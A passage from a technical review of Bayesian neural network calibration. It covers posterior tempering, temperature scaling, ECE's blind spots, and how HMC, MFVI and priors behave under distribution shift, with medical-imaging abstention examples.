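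In Wenzel and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, cooling improved both accuracy and calibration. Their posterior at $T = 1$ performed poorly, so there was a lot of room for improvement. Even at their lowest temperature, they may still have been averaging several different networks, whereas a Laplace approximation at low temperature does not.

A similar trade-off appears in a recent language model that fills in text in parallel instead of word by word. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) made only the last layers Bayesian and varied how tightly the prior constrained their weights. One setting had 59.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.223, and another had 58.4% and 0.147, although the two also differed in how readily the model committed to its output. The second setting improved calibration with little loss of accuracy, but loosening the prior further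 could reduce accuracy a lot.

### When every temperature gives the same predictions

Tempering may also fail to change calibration at all. This follows from the theorem of McLatchie and colleagues about models whose posterior concentrates on one parameter setting. Their proof, which appeared in the statistics journal *Biometrika* in 2025, has four steps:

1. With enough data, nearly all of the posterior's probability lies in a small region around the best-fitting parameters. This holds at every temperature in a fixed range.
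2. Parameters close to each other give nearly the same predictions.
3. The average over the posterior is therefore close to the prediction from the best-fitting parameters alone.
4. That single prediction doesn't depend on the temperature, so all the tempered predictions are close to each other too.

In the notation used here, with high probability,

$$d_{\text{TV}}\big(\text{best-fit prediction},\ \text{tempered prediction}\big) \leq 2\max\Big\{\varepsilon_n + e^{-Cn\varepsilon_n^2/(TM)},\ \nu_n\Big\}$$

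Here $d_{\text{TV}}$ is total variation, $\varepsilon_n$ is the size of the small region, and $\nu_n$ measures how far the fitted parameters are from the best ones. $C$ is a constant, and $M$ measures how sharply predictions change with the parameters. The temperature $T$ appears only in the exponent, where a large enough $n$ outweighs any fixed $T$.

McLatchie and colleagues estimated the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1 on 1,000 simulated datasets, using temperatures from 100 down to 0.01. The distance between the prediction and the truth hardly changed except at the highest temperatures. We can see why with a flat prior, where the forecast variance after $n$ measurements is $1 + T/n$. With 100 measurements, the variance is 1.01 at $T = 1$ and 1.0001 at $T = 0.01$.

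The proof doesn't assume that the model is right. If the model is wrong, the best-fitting parameters give miscalibrated predictions, and so does the tempered posterior at every temperature in the range. *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions* (Wu and Martin, 2021) gives an example where a Gaussian model assumes too little noise. If the assumed variance is 0.4 times the real one, the next measurement falls below the model's 95% upper limit only about 85% of the time. Warming the posterior could fix this, but it would take $T \approx 150$ with 100 measurements and $T \approx 15{,}000$ with 10,000. Cooling makes the problem slightly worse.

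Temperature can still greatly affect predictions when the sample is small. Another example from McLatchie and colleagues predicts a series of successes and failures, using a beta distribution as the prior for the success rate. If the true rate is 70%, the first three results will all be failures with probability 2.7%. After those three failures, the Bayesian prediction with a flat prior gives the next failure a probability of 0.80. At $T = 0.1$ that probability is 0.97, and it approaches 1 as $T$ approaches 0. Even with 100 results, temperature still affected predictions in some of their simulated datasets. A hospital with 50,000 scans might still have a small sample for a rare lesion, perhaps only three scans.

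### What carries over to neural networks

BNNs fall outside the theorem because many different weight settings give the same predictions, so the posterior has no single point to concentrate on.

Ng, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning*, point to an older result that does cover neural networks. Averaged over possible training sets, the expected loss on new data is approximately

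$$\text{lowest loss in the model} + \frac{1}{n}\Big[T\,(\lambda - \nu) + \nu\Big]$$

where $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are positive numbers that depend on the model, the prior and the true distribution. In a simple, correct model with $d$ parameters, both equal $d/2$ and the temperature cancels out. In a neural network they are generally unknown, and $\nu$ itself changes with $T$, so the temperature can matter. Its effect is still divided by $n$, which suggests that it fades eventually. But the formula is for very large $n$, and a network with more weights than training examples may be nowhere near that point.

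Whether or not the posterior concentrates, tempering only reweights the networks, so the averaged probability lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that individual networks give. Suppose the disease is present in 60% of scans of some kind, but every network with appreciable weight gives "disease" a probability of at least 0.95 on them. Cooling can't bring the confidence below 0.95, and warming could do so only by giving appreciable weight to networks that fit the data worse.

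### Tempering the prediction as well

One proposed remedy is to temper twice. The "twice-tempered" predictive raises each network's predicted probabilities to the power $1/T$, in addition to tempering the likelihood in the posterior:

$$p_{\text{twice}}(y\mid x,\mathcal{D}) \propto \int p(y\mid x,w)^{1/T}\,p_{\text{temp}}(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw$$

In the example with too little assumed noise, this also multiplies the noise variance by $T$. $T = 2.5$ then gives the correct 95% limit with either 100 or 10,000 measurements.

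McLatchie and colleagues credit the idea to Wu and Martin, who described it but preferred a simpler version that tempers only the prediction and keeps the ordinary posterior. Their algorithm resamples the data to estimate how often a prediction limit holds, and adjusts the temperature until that rate matches the target. In one test they fitted a gamma distribution to 400 values from a log-normal distribution, which has a heavier tail. The ordinary 95% limit held 87.6% of the time and the adjusted one 94.3%.

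But each limit needed a different temperature, averaging about 1.5 for the 90% limit, 2.0 for the 95% limit and 3.1 for the 99% limit. Wu and Martin say that one tuning parameter can't generally correct a wrong model everywhere. For abstention, this means that a temperature tuned to make 90% confidence match accuracy may leave 99% confidence too high.

For a classifier, raising the class probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them is the same as logit scaling with $s = T$. A cold twice-tempered posterior therefore sharpens each network's predictions and also concentrates on fewer networks. Ng and colleagues compared essentially this form, normalising each network's probabilities before averaging, with ordinary averages from tempered posteriors. With the best temperature for each, tempering twice gave better held-out log-likelihoods on three regression tasks, a practically equal one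 on MNIST, and a worse one on CIFAR-10 with augmentation (−0.279 against −0.229). They didn't measure ECE, so these results are only indirect evidence about calibration.

A newer proposal changes the posterior more fundamentally. Bayes' rule favours parameters that predict well on their own. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) instead chooses the weighting of parameters whose averaged prediction scores best, with a penalty for moving away from the prior. This posterior concentrates as usual if the model is right, but it can stay spread out however much data arrives if the model is wrong, because different parameters explain different parts of the data. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) applies it to a nuclear physics problem where the Bayesian 68% interval covered only half of the observations, and reports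 a substantially more faithful spread.

### Choosing a temperature

Researchers usually choose $T$ by grid search, sampling from the posterior at several temperatures and keeping the temperature that scores best on validation data. Each temperature needs its own sampling run. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Ng and colleagues, each run took more than four hours, so their grid of nine temperatures took about 40 hours.

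Ng and colleagues instead train one ordinary network with an extra parameter that multiplies its logits and is fitted along with the weights. This multiplier measures how sharp the predictions should be to match the labels, and its inverse becomes the temperature for a single sampling run. The method resembles logit scaling, but they found that fitting the multiplier during training, rather than afterwards, was key to getting a good temperature for the posterior.

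| CIFAR-10 result | Ordinary network | $T = 1$ | Estimated $T$ | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no augmentation | 84.9% | 89.1% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| Accuracy, augmentation | 91.9% | 88.4% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| Log-likelihood, no augmentation | −1.138 | −0.333 | −0.317 | −0.319 |
| Log-likelihood, augmentation | −1.234 | −0.343 | −0.232 | −0.229 |

The estimate did as well as the grid search and was about eight times faster on the larger models, but it varied between runs. In five repetitions on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, the estimated $T$ was about 0.29 three times and about 0.05 twice. The scores were nearly the same at both temperatures, but confidence on individual images can differ, so two hospitals with the same data and code could refer different patients.

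Validation scores can be just as unstable in simple models. In the Gaussian example of McLatchie and colleagues, cross-validation on small samples mostly chose one of two extremes, ignoring either the data or all uncertainty about the mean.

The best temperature also depends on the score:

- In the study by Pitas and Arbel, accuracy favoured the coldest posteriors, while the best log-likelihood came from a cold posterior, a warm one or $T = 1$, depending on the dataset.
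- Fortuin and others (2022) found that warmer posteriors tended to have lower ECE, as Ng and colleagues report. Izmailov and colleagues saw a slight tendency the other way on IMDB.
- On a small dataset about the strength of concrete, the estimator of Ng and colleagues chose warm temperatures, between about 6 and 12. This improved the log-likelihood from −0.506 to −0.186, but the average squared error was, if anything, slightly worse.

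Tuning the temperature for accuracy therefore may not improve abstention. A clinic that plans to answer 80% of cases could instead choose the temperature with the lowest error rate on the 80% of validation scans where the model is most confident, then check calibration separately. Neither Ng and colleagues nor Pitas and Arbel compared temperatures by this error rate.

### Cheaper ways to calibrate

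If the only aim is calibration on familiar data, tuning a posterior's temperature takes more computation than logit scaling, which needs only one pass through a validation set and a fit of one number. *VOLTA* (2026) proves that the loss has a single minimum as a function of $1/s$, so the fit is easy. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) compared several methods on language models answering multiple-choice questions. Logit scaling gave the best ECE on most models when the calibration data matched the test data, but it was unreliable when they didn't.

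More elaborate corrections seem to add little. In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) trained large image classifiers on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with correction methods of varying complexity. Fitting the correction during training generally worked at least as well as fitting it afterwards, and the simple and complex methods fitted during training performed similarly. One of the more complex methods, which has 10,100 parameters on CIFAR-100, failed to converge on that dataset when fitted after training.

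Deep ensembles take more compute because they need several training runs, but they also improve accuracy. They need to be calibrated as a group, because averaging well-calibrated networks can produce an underconfident ensemble. For example, suppose two networks each give a confidence of 0.8 and are each right 80% of the time on a two-class problem, with independent errors. They agree on 68% of cases and are right on 94% of those, but their average confidence on them is still 0.8.

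In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) used image, graph, tabular and text data to compare scaling each network separately with fitting one constant to the ensemble's averaged prediction. They found clear benefits from the joint fit, which requires no extra training. Applying the constant before or after averaging worked about equally well.

The same approach would work for a BNN. Instead of using one temperature for both purposes, a clinic could choose the posterior temperature at which the averaged probabilities rank cases best, and then fit $s$ to those probabilities to correct the overall level of confidence.

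### Where logit scaling provably fails

Logit scaling has a limit that more calibration data can't remove. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) considers inputs that could belong to either of two overlapping classes. It assumes that the network has confidently fitted every training label and that its outputs change little near each training point. In the overlap, the network therefore predicts the label of a nearby training example with high confidence, although the other label is equally likely.

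Dividing the logits by a constant can soften this prediction, but only towards equal probabilities for all classes. The correct probabilities are one half for each of the two overlapping classes and zero for the rest. The network's logits don't contain that information, so scaling can't recover it. Chidambaram and Ge prove that the remaining error grows with the number of classes as fast as the error of a uniform guess, even if the person choosing the constant knows the true probabilities.

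A simplified case with 100 classes shows what this does to abstention. Half of the inputs are clear, and the network always gets them right. The other half lie in overlaps between classes, and it gets half of those right. Its confidence is the same on every input. Overall accuracy is 75%, so the best constant lowers every confidence to 0.75. The ECE is then zero, but confidence should be 1 on the clear inputs and 0.5 on the ambiguous ones. Because it is 0.75 on both, no confidence threshold can separate them.

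Chidambaram and Ge found that training on blends of images and their labels gave much better calibration on image datasets with added label noise, which creates this kind of overlap. A BNN could also do better if its networks disagreed in the overlap, because their average would then split the probability between the right two classes. Cooling would work against this by removing some of the disagreement.

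### What a low ECE can hide

The overlap example had an ECE of zero because errors in opposite directions cancelled within one bin. Errors can also cancel between groups of patients. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.95 on each of 1,000 scans, and is right on 864 of the 900 from adults and 86 of the 100 from children. Its overall accuracy is exactly 95%, so the ECE is again zero, but its error rate for children is 14%, not the 5% implied by its confidence.

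Cancellation is a particular problem at high confidence, where a system decides to answer on its own. ECE is commonly computed with ten bins of equal width, which puts all predictions with confidence between 0.9 and 1 together. If 500 predictions have a confidence of 0.91, another 500 have 0.99, and both groups are right 95% of the time, the bin has zero calibration error. But a clinic that answers only above 0.98 expects an error rate of about 1% and gets 5%. Cooling tends to push predictions into this top bin, where ECE can miss such errors.

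The usual ECE also considers only the top class. In the overlap example, the equally likely second class gets a probability of about 0.0025 after scaling, which the ECE doesn't count as an error. If the second class is a cancer, a doctor who reads the full list of probabilities would be badly misled. Proper scoring rules do penalise this error, so Kalampalikis and colleagues report log-likelihood and the Brier score in their main results and leave ECE to an appendix.

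*Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) addresses uneven calibration by fitting two logit-scaling constants to a Bayesian classifier, one for each of two regions defined by the classifier's confidence and uncertainty. Unlike a single constant, two can correct overconfidence in one region and underconfidence in the other. But neither would help the children in the example, because their scans have the same confidence as the adults' scans. To find that error, the clinic has to measure accuracy separately for each group of patients it can identify, counting only the answers it would give.

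## Why Bayesian uncertainty can fail when inputs change

A temperature that gives good calibration on a clinic's current patients may no longer do so when the clinic buys a new camera. Premise 3 of the argument for abstention requires the network to become suitably uncertain on the new images. People usually expect this because networks that agree on familiar images should disagree on unfamiliar ones. Whether they do depends on which weights the training data constrain and how the inference method treats the rest.

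### The most exact method loses the most accuracy

Izmailov and colleagues compared HMC with methods that need less computation on CIFAR-10 images with 16 kinds of corruption, each at five intensities. HMC was the most accurate method on clean images, but on the corrupted ones it was no better than a single ordinary network.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
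| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 18.7 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 10.5 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% | 11.5 |
| MFVI | 86.5% | 75.4% | 11.1 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 12.4 |

The stochastic-gradient sampler whose predictions on clean images were closest to HMC's lost more accuracy than plain SGLD, falling to 76.4%. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the gains others had reported for Bayesian methods on corrupted images may be a sign that those methods approximated the posterior poorly.

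Some failures are much larger than the averages show. On the most heavily pixelated images, which people can still easily recognise, HMC was right 44% of the time and the single network 69%. On clean images, HMC had led by more than five percentage points.

### Weights that the training data never constrain

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced much of this failure to weights that have no effect on the training data. Their simplest case is a pixel that is black in every training image, like the corners of the handwritten digits in MNIST. Such a pixel has the value zero, so its weight $w_k$ in the first layer always multiplies zero. Changing $w_k$ changes no prediction on the training set, and the likelihood doesn't depend on it. If the prior treats $w_k$ as independent of all the other weights $w_{-k}$, the posterior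 splits into two factors:

$$p(w\mid\mathcal{D}) = p(w_{-k}\mid\mathcal{D})\;p(w_k)$$

Their lemma is that the posterior for $w_k$ equals the prior, so every network drawn from the posterior has a random value for that weight. Ordinary training instead picks the most probable value, which is zero under a Gaussian prior centred on zero, so the trained network ignores the pixel.

Differences between sampled weights on a pixel have no effect while that pixel is black. Suppose a scan has 100 pixels that were always black in training, and each of their weights has a prior standard deviation of 0.1. A fault in the new camera gives all these pixels a value of 3. In each sampled network, they add a random amount to the input of every first-layer unit, with a standard deviation of $0.1 \times 3 \times \sqrt{100} = 3$. If the rest of the image contributes values of around 1, the random amount will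 usually be larger.

Averaging over many networks doesn't simply cancel these disturbances, because a ReLU unit replaces negative inputs with zero. A disturbance that averages zero before the unit therefore averages about 1.2 after it, and later layers receive signals unlike any they received in training.

Permanently black pixels are easy to find and remove, but the result also holds for any linear dependency among the inputs. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness in the training images. Their joint contribution to a unit is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 = (w_1+w_2)x_1$, so the data constrain the sum of the weights and say nothing about the difference. More generally, if every training input satisfies $\sum_i c_i x_i = c_0$, and the first-layer weights and the bias $b$ have independent Gaussian priors with the same variance $\alpha^2$, then the combination

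$$\sum_i c_i w_i - c_0 b$$

keeps its prior distribution for every unit in the first layer. (The constants are scaled so that their squares, including that of $c_0$, sum to one, which makes the variance $\alpha^2$.) Ordinary training sets the combination to zero. A new image that breaks the dependency exposes the random value.

Convolutional networks apply the same small filter to every patch of an image, so for them the result concerns dependencies within patches. This explains which corruptions do the most harm. Convolutional BNNs cope well when a digit is moved sideways, because its patches stay much the same, but random noise breaks dependencies in every direction. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues checked the mechanism by adding noise to MNIST digits along selected directions. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least reduced the BNN's accuracy but barely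 affected the ordinary network. The two networks did about equally well when the noise was along the 50 directions of greatest variation.

A small training set leaves more directions unconstrained, and can make HMC less accurate than ordinary training even without a shift. With 50 training digits, HMC's accuracy was 53.4%, against 66.4% for ordinary training. With 100 digits it was 65.4% against 74.3%, and with 1,000 both reached about 90%.

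### What cooling does to those weights

The lemma also implies that the effect of tempering depends on whether the prior is tempered too. A cold posterior sharpens both the prior and the likelihood, so the variance of an unconstrained weight shrinks from $v$ to $Tv$. At $T = 0.01$, the standard deviation of the disturbance from the faulty camera is 0.3 instead of 3. Tempering only the likelihood leaves it at 3 at any temperature, because the likelihood doesn't depend on the unconstrained weights.

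Cooling the whole posterior should therefore help against noise. In their first study, Izmailov and colleagues found that it helped a small fully connected network on MNIST. Under strong noise, a single network drawn by HMC at $T = 1$ was right about 20% of the time, compared with nearly 60% for an ordinarily trained network. At $T = 0.001$, HMC was about as accurate as ordinary training.

The follow-up tested $T = 0.01$ on a much wider range of corruptions, with less encouraging results. On MNIST, cooling improved accuracy under some kinds of noise but reduced it on brightened images and images with a stripe drawn across them. Averaged over all the corruptions, it made no significant difference. Further tests at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 with two prior variances gave similar results, with large gains on noise and little gain on other corruptions.

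On CIFAR-10, cooling again helped with noise but improved results only marginally overall, and accuracy on clean images fell considerably. This comparison is harder to interpret than the MNIST one because the prior variance also differed, at 1/3 for the cold posterior and 1/100 for the untempered one. Both MNIST posteriors used 1/100.

Cooling probably does little for brightness changes because they harm the network in a different way. Adding a constant $c$ to every pixel shifts a filter's output by $c$ times the sum of the filter's weights. If the shift is large and negative, the ReLU units that follow may output zero everywhere, and the network loses whatever the filter had detected. The training images constrain the weights of a useful filter, so shrinking the unconstrained weights doesn't solve the problem.

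### Priors that shrink unused directions

If the trouble comes from the prior, changing the prior is another remedy. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues first tried heavier-tailed priors, including Laplace and Student-t, which did not solve the problem, and then designed two priors for the first layer.

The first, called EmpCov, uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$ of the training inputs:

$$p(w^{1}) = \mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha\Sigma_x + \epsilon I)$$

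Here $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. In a direction where the training inputs never vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$, so the weights stay near zero there. For a convolutional network on MNIST, EmpCov raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, and under impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, from 90.7% to 96.5%. It improved accuracy only slightly, if at all, under brightness changes or fog.

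The second prior addresses those cases by favouring filters whose weights sum to nearly zero, so that a uniform change in brightness mostly cancels out. It greatly improved accuracy on brightened and foggy digits, but not on digits with Gaussian noise. Each prior helps with the kind of shift it was designed for. When the experimenters added a misleading cue to the training digits and removed it for the test, EmpCov did not help, because the cue was a major source of variation in the training images.

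EmpCov removes a possible reason to abstain, and accuracy doesn't measure that loss. The random weights made the networks disagree when a black corner lit up, which could have been a reason to call an expert. With EmpCov, all the networks largely ignore the corner. That is right for a camera fault, but it would be wrong if the new camera had a wider field of view and the corner contained a lesion.

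### Mean-field inference errs in both directions

Most users of BNNs rely on an approximate posterior, which may treat the unconstrained directions very differently from the exact one. Odgers and colleagues show, in a setting simple enough to solve exactly, that MFVI's reputation for understating uncertainty is only partly deserved.

The setting is linear regression, where the output is a weighted sum of $P$ inputs plus Gaussian noise. The prior and noise level are correct, so the exact posterior gives the right uncertainty. MFVI finds the exact posterior mean, so only its variance can be wrong. Excluding noise, the predictive variance for an input $x$ is $x^\top\Sigma x$ under the exact posterior and $x^\top S x$ under MFVI, where $\Sigma$ and $S$ are the covariance matrices of the weights. MFVI treats the weights as independent, so $S$ is diagonal.

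The exact posterior has $P$ perpendicular principal directions $v_q$, with variances $\delta_q$. The variance $d_p$ that MFVI gives to weight $p$ is a weighted harmonic mean of them:

$$\frac{1}{d_p} = \sum_{q=1}^{P} \frac{\omega_{pq}}{\delta_q}$$

The number $\omega_{pq}$ measures how closely direction $q$ aligns with the axis of weight $p$, and these numbers sum to one for each weight. The exact posterior variance of a weight is the ordinary mean of the variances along each direction, weighted by $\omega_{pq}$. MFVI instead gives the harmonic mean with the same weighting, which is never larger. It therefore never overstates the variance of a single weight, which is why it has a reputation for underestimating uncertainty.

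Predictions combine many weights, and there a second result applies. Let $R(v_q)$ be MFVI's predictive variance divided by the exact one, for an input pointing along $v_q$. Averaged over all the principal directions, this ratio is exactly 1:

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{q=1}^{P} R(v_q) = 1$$

If MFVI understates the variance in some of these directions, it must overstate the variance in others. When the prior has the same variance for every weight, MFVI can overstate but not understate the variance in the direction in which the training inputs vary most.

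The main theorem says that, averaged over the training inputs, MFVI's predictive variance is at least as large as the exact one. The proof is short. Write $N$ for the number of training examples, $\sigma^2$ for the noise variance and $1/\alpha$ for the prior variance, with inputs centred on zero. For either covariance matrix $A$, the average predictive variance over the training inputs is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\Big[\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^{-1}A) - \alpha\,\mathrm{Tr}(A)\Big]$$

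where the trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first trace equals $P$ for both matrices. The second is the total variance of the weights, which is smaller for MFVI, so MFVI subtracts less and ends up with the larger average. By understating the uncertainty about the weights, MFVI overstates the uncertainty of predictions on familiar data.

### Why one temperature can't serve both kinds of data

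An example shows how large these errors can be. Suppose all the training inputs lie on one line that makes equal angles with all the axes, so that in two dimensions $x_1 = x_2$. The prior variance is 1 in every direction, and the data reduce the exact variance to 0.1 along the line but leave it at 1 in every perpendicular direction. MFVI's variance for each weight is the harmonic mean of the variances in all directions, which in two dimensions is $1/(0.5/0.1 + 0.5/1) = 0.18$. In 1,024 dimensions it is 0.99, because the mean includes 1,023 directions the data don't inform. The table gives the predictive variance for inputs of length one.

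| Dimensions | Input | Exact variance | MFVI variance | $T$ that makes them equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | On the line | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 2 | Perpendicular to it | 1.00 | 0.18 | 5.5 |
| 1,024 | On the line | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 1,024 | Perpendicular to it | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

In this linear model, cooling multiplies MFVI's variance by $T$ everywhere, so the last column is the exact variance divided by MFVI's. No single temperature is right for both kinds of input. In 1,024 dimensions, a user who tunes $T$ on familiar data would choose about 0.1, which corrects the variance on the line but makes it ten times too small off the line.

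Abstention is even less reliable than the table suggests. Suppose a system refers any case with a variance above 0.5. With the exact posterior, it answers inputs on the line and refers the perpendicular ones. With MFVI in 1,024 dimensions, it refers both at $T = 1$ and answers both at $T = 0.1$. MFVI gives the two inputs the same variance at every temperature, so no choice of temperature or threshold can separate them.

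Odgers and colleagues simulated data of this kind, again in two and 1,024 dimensions, with 10,000 repetitions each, and scored the predictions by log-likelihood. On familiar inputs, the best temperature was below 1 in both, and much lower in 1,024 dimensions, where untempered MFVI had learned almost nothing from the data. On perpendicular inputs, the best temperature was above 1 in two dimensions and about 1 in 1,024.

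In 1,024 dimensions, cooling too far harmed performance on familiar inputs much less than cooling too little did. At $T = 0$ the model has no uncertainty about its weights, yet it did far better than MFVI at $T = 1$. Someone who validates only on familiar data therefore has little reason to avoid a temperature that removes nearly all the uncertainty.

The same pattern appeared with real data. The researchers took regression datasets from the public UCI repository and replaced the inputs with 500 fixed nonlinear functions of them, which keeps the model linear in its weights. To create a shift, they sorted each dataset by one input and held out part of the range. They then found the temperature at which MFVI's predictions were closest to those of the exact posterior, using several measures of distance and 15 random splits. On familiar test data, the best temperature was below 1 for every dataset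 and every measure. On the shifted data, it was always higher and often above 1.

These experiments show that temperature tuning can fail this way, but there is very little evidence on how often it does so in deep networks. For direct evidence, Odgers and colleagues trained two small networks with MFVI on points from a sine curve. They found clearly wider uncertainty over the observed range with 512 units per layer than with 16, as the theory predicts for more weights and the same data, but they did not look for the best temperature on shifted data. There is also indirect reason to expect the result to carry over to deep networks, where the loss is steep in a few directions of weight space and nearly flat in the rest, much like the example with one informed direction and 1,023 uninformed ones.

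The comparison of seven methods by Cheng and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because it didn't test shifted data or temperatures above 1. The missing experiment would test a deep network at temperatures below and above 1 and record the best temperature separately for familiar and shifted images.

### Matching the posterior and being right

The linear results seem to recommend warming MFVI for shifted data, to bring it closer to the exact posterior. The HMC results seem to recommend staying away from the exact posterior on shifted data. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues compared the methods directly on corrupted digits, with a fully connected network:

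| Test images | Ordinary network | MFVI | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

A small number of samples can't explain HMC's poor results. Most of those results used about 100 samples, but accuracy on brightened images was still only 23.4% with 1,200.

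Both papers describe the same property of MFVI. It can't represent a wide spread in a direction that cuts across several weights, so it shrinks the spread there. In the linear model this removes uncertainty that ought to be present. In the network it removes some of the random disturbance, which makes MFVI more accurate than HMC. (Permanently black pixels are an exception, because each one involves a single weight, and MFVI can leave that weight at the prior.)

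The extra spread affects the average prediction differently in the two models. In linear regression with a prior centred on zero, moving an input off the training subspace widens the predictive distribution but leaves its mean unchanged. Exact inference therefore predicts no worse than ordinary training and also reports that the prediction is uncertain, which is ideal for abstention. In a neural network, the same spread passes through nonlinear units and changes the average prediction. The exact posterior is only as good as its prior in these directions, and the prior was not chosen to handle lit-up corners.

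A less accurate system can be safer if its confidence falls with its accuracy. Suppose one system is right on 70 of 100 noisy scans with a confidence of 0.95 on each, while another is right on 43 with a confidence of about 0.45 on each. If scans with confidence below 0.9 go to an expert, the first system answers all 100 and gets 30 wrong, while the second refers them all. The unconstrained weights could plausibly produce the second kind of behaviour, since they vary randomly between sampled networks and should push those networks towards different classes.

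Both HMC studies measured whether confidence fell enough on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, using ECE and log-likelihood. ECE is relevant because it is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy. In the first study, by Izmailov and colleagues, HMC on a ResNet-20 had poor log-likelihood under most corruptions and mixed ECE results. In the follow-up, which used a smaller convolutional network, HMC beat a single network on both measures on average, but did much worse than a deep ensemble of ten networks when the corruption was severe. On heavily pixelated images and images with severe impulse noise, HMC did worse than even the single network on both measures.

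Confidence seems to fall when inputs change, but not reliably. On pixelated images, where HMC's loss of accuracy was most striking, its confidence fell too little to make up for that loss. Cooling did not fix this. Among the Bayesian variants in the follow-up, only EmpCov consistently matched the deep ensemble on log-likelihood and ECE. A clinic needs to know the error rate on the images left after a system abstains on those it is least confident about, but neither study measured it.

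Even with perfectly ranked confidence, HMC could answer at most about 440 of 1,000 heavily pixelated images without error, compared with about 690 for the single network. The expert would therefore have to handle about 250 more images than with the single network. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues argue that a good uncertainty estimate shouldn't be very high for an image that is only slightly unusual and still clearly recognisable.

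### Uncertainty between and beyond the data

The shifts so far changed inputs in directions that the training data never varied in. A new input can also lie in a gap between two groups of training data. For example, a clinic might have training scans from children and from people over 60, and then receive a patient aged 35. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), by Foong and others, found that MFVI is often overconfident in such gaps. MFVI did well on ordinary regression benchmarks, where test points come at random from the same regions as the training data, but it could fail catastrophically when the test points came from a gap.

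A theorem about networks with one hidden layer partly explains this failure. As *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) summarises it, the variance of an MFVI network's output between two points can't exceed the sum of the variances at those points, subject to some important conditions. If the variance is 0.01 at both ends of a gap, it can be at most 0.02 in the middle, however wide the gap is. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) tested random pairs of clusters in five dimensions. Both MFVI and Monte Carlo dropout were often more confident between the clusters than at them. Monte Carlo dropout gets its spread of predictions by randomly switching off parts of one network.

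The theorem doesn't apply to deeper networks. With enough units, an MFVI network with more layers can in principle represent any pattern of uncertainty, and *Liberty or Depth* (2020) demonstrated a three-layer network that was correctly less certain in a gap in the data. But training won't necessarily find the right pattern. In the experiments in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference*, deeper networks still understated the uncertainty between clusters of data, or were sometimes as uncertain at the data as between the clusters.

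Exact inference does better on this problem. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) attributes the overconfidence to the approximations, since neither HMC nor the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network shows it. When Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on a curve with three separate groups of points, the uncertainty was likewise low near the points and high away from them.

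However, that behaviour isn't guaranteed. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) describes a thought experiment with only two possible functions, which differ at every input. Enough training data from a limited region identifies the right function and removes all epistemic uncertainty, even in regions with no data. This certainty is correct if one of the two functions is true everywhere, but dangerous if the true function changes outside the region. Cooling concentrates the posterior on one function after fewer examples.

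Neural networks can represent far more than two functions, but the architecture still favours some over others. To study this without approximation error, D'Angelo and Henning used infinitely wide networks, whose exact posterior is a Gaussian process. In a Gaussian process, the kernel sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs are related. With the common RBF kernel, this relation weakens as the inputs get farther apart. If the prior variance and the kernel's length scale are both 1, one noise-free observation leaves a variance of $1 - e^{-d^2}$ at distance $d$. The variance is 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2, where uncertainty is nearly back to its prior level.

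The kernels of common architectures don't behave this way. The kernel of a ReLU network depends on both the angle between two inputs and their size. An extreme case is a ReLU network without bias terms, where multiplying the input by ten multiplies every output score by ten. If all the networks in the posterior give the same class the highest probability for an image $x$, they give that class an even higher probability for $10x$. This is true even if the posterior is exact and $10x$ is far from anything in the training set.

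*Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) reports that, with two clusters of training points, the uncertainty from common infinitely wide architectures did not follow the distribution of the data. Finite networks sampled with HMC behaved consistently with the infinite ones. The successful HMC example used a different architecture and one-dimensional data, so the two results are compatible. Whether uncertainty rises away from the training data therefore depends on the architecture and prior, and has to be checked in each case.

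Choosing a prior that makes uncertainty rise everywhere away from the data would also make it harder for a network to generalise. D'Angelo and Henning argue that good generalisation and high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs conflict, because the prior knowledge that lets a network generalise usually applies to all inputs alike. If a clinic builds in the knowledge that overall brightness doesn't affect the diagnosis, its networks will cope better with a new camera, but they will also agree with each other about a photograph that is too dark to diagnose.

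## How well uncertainty identifies errors on shifted data

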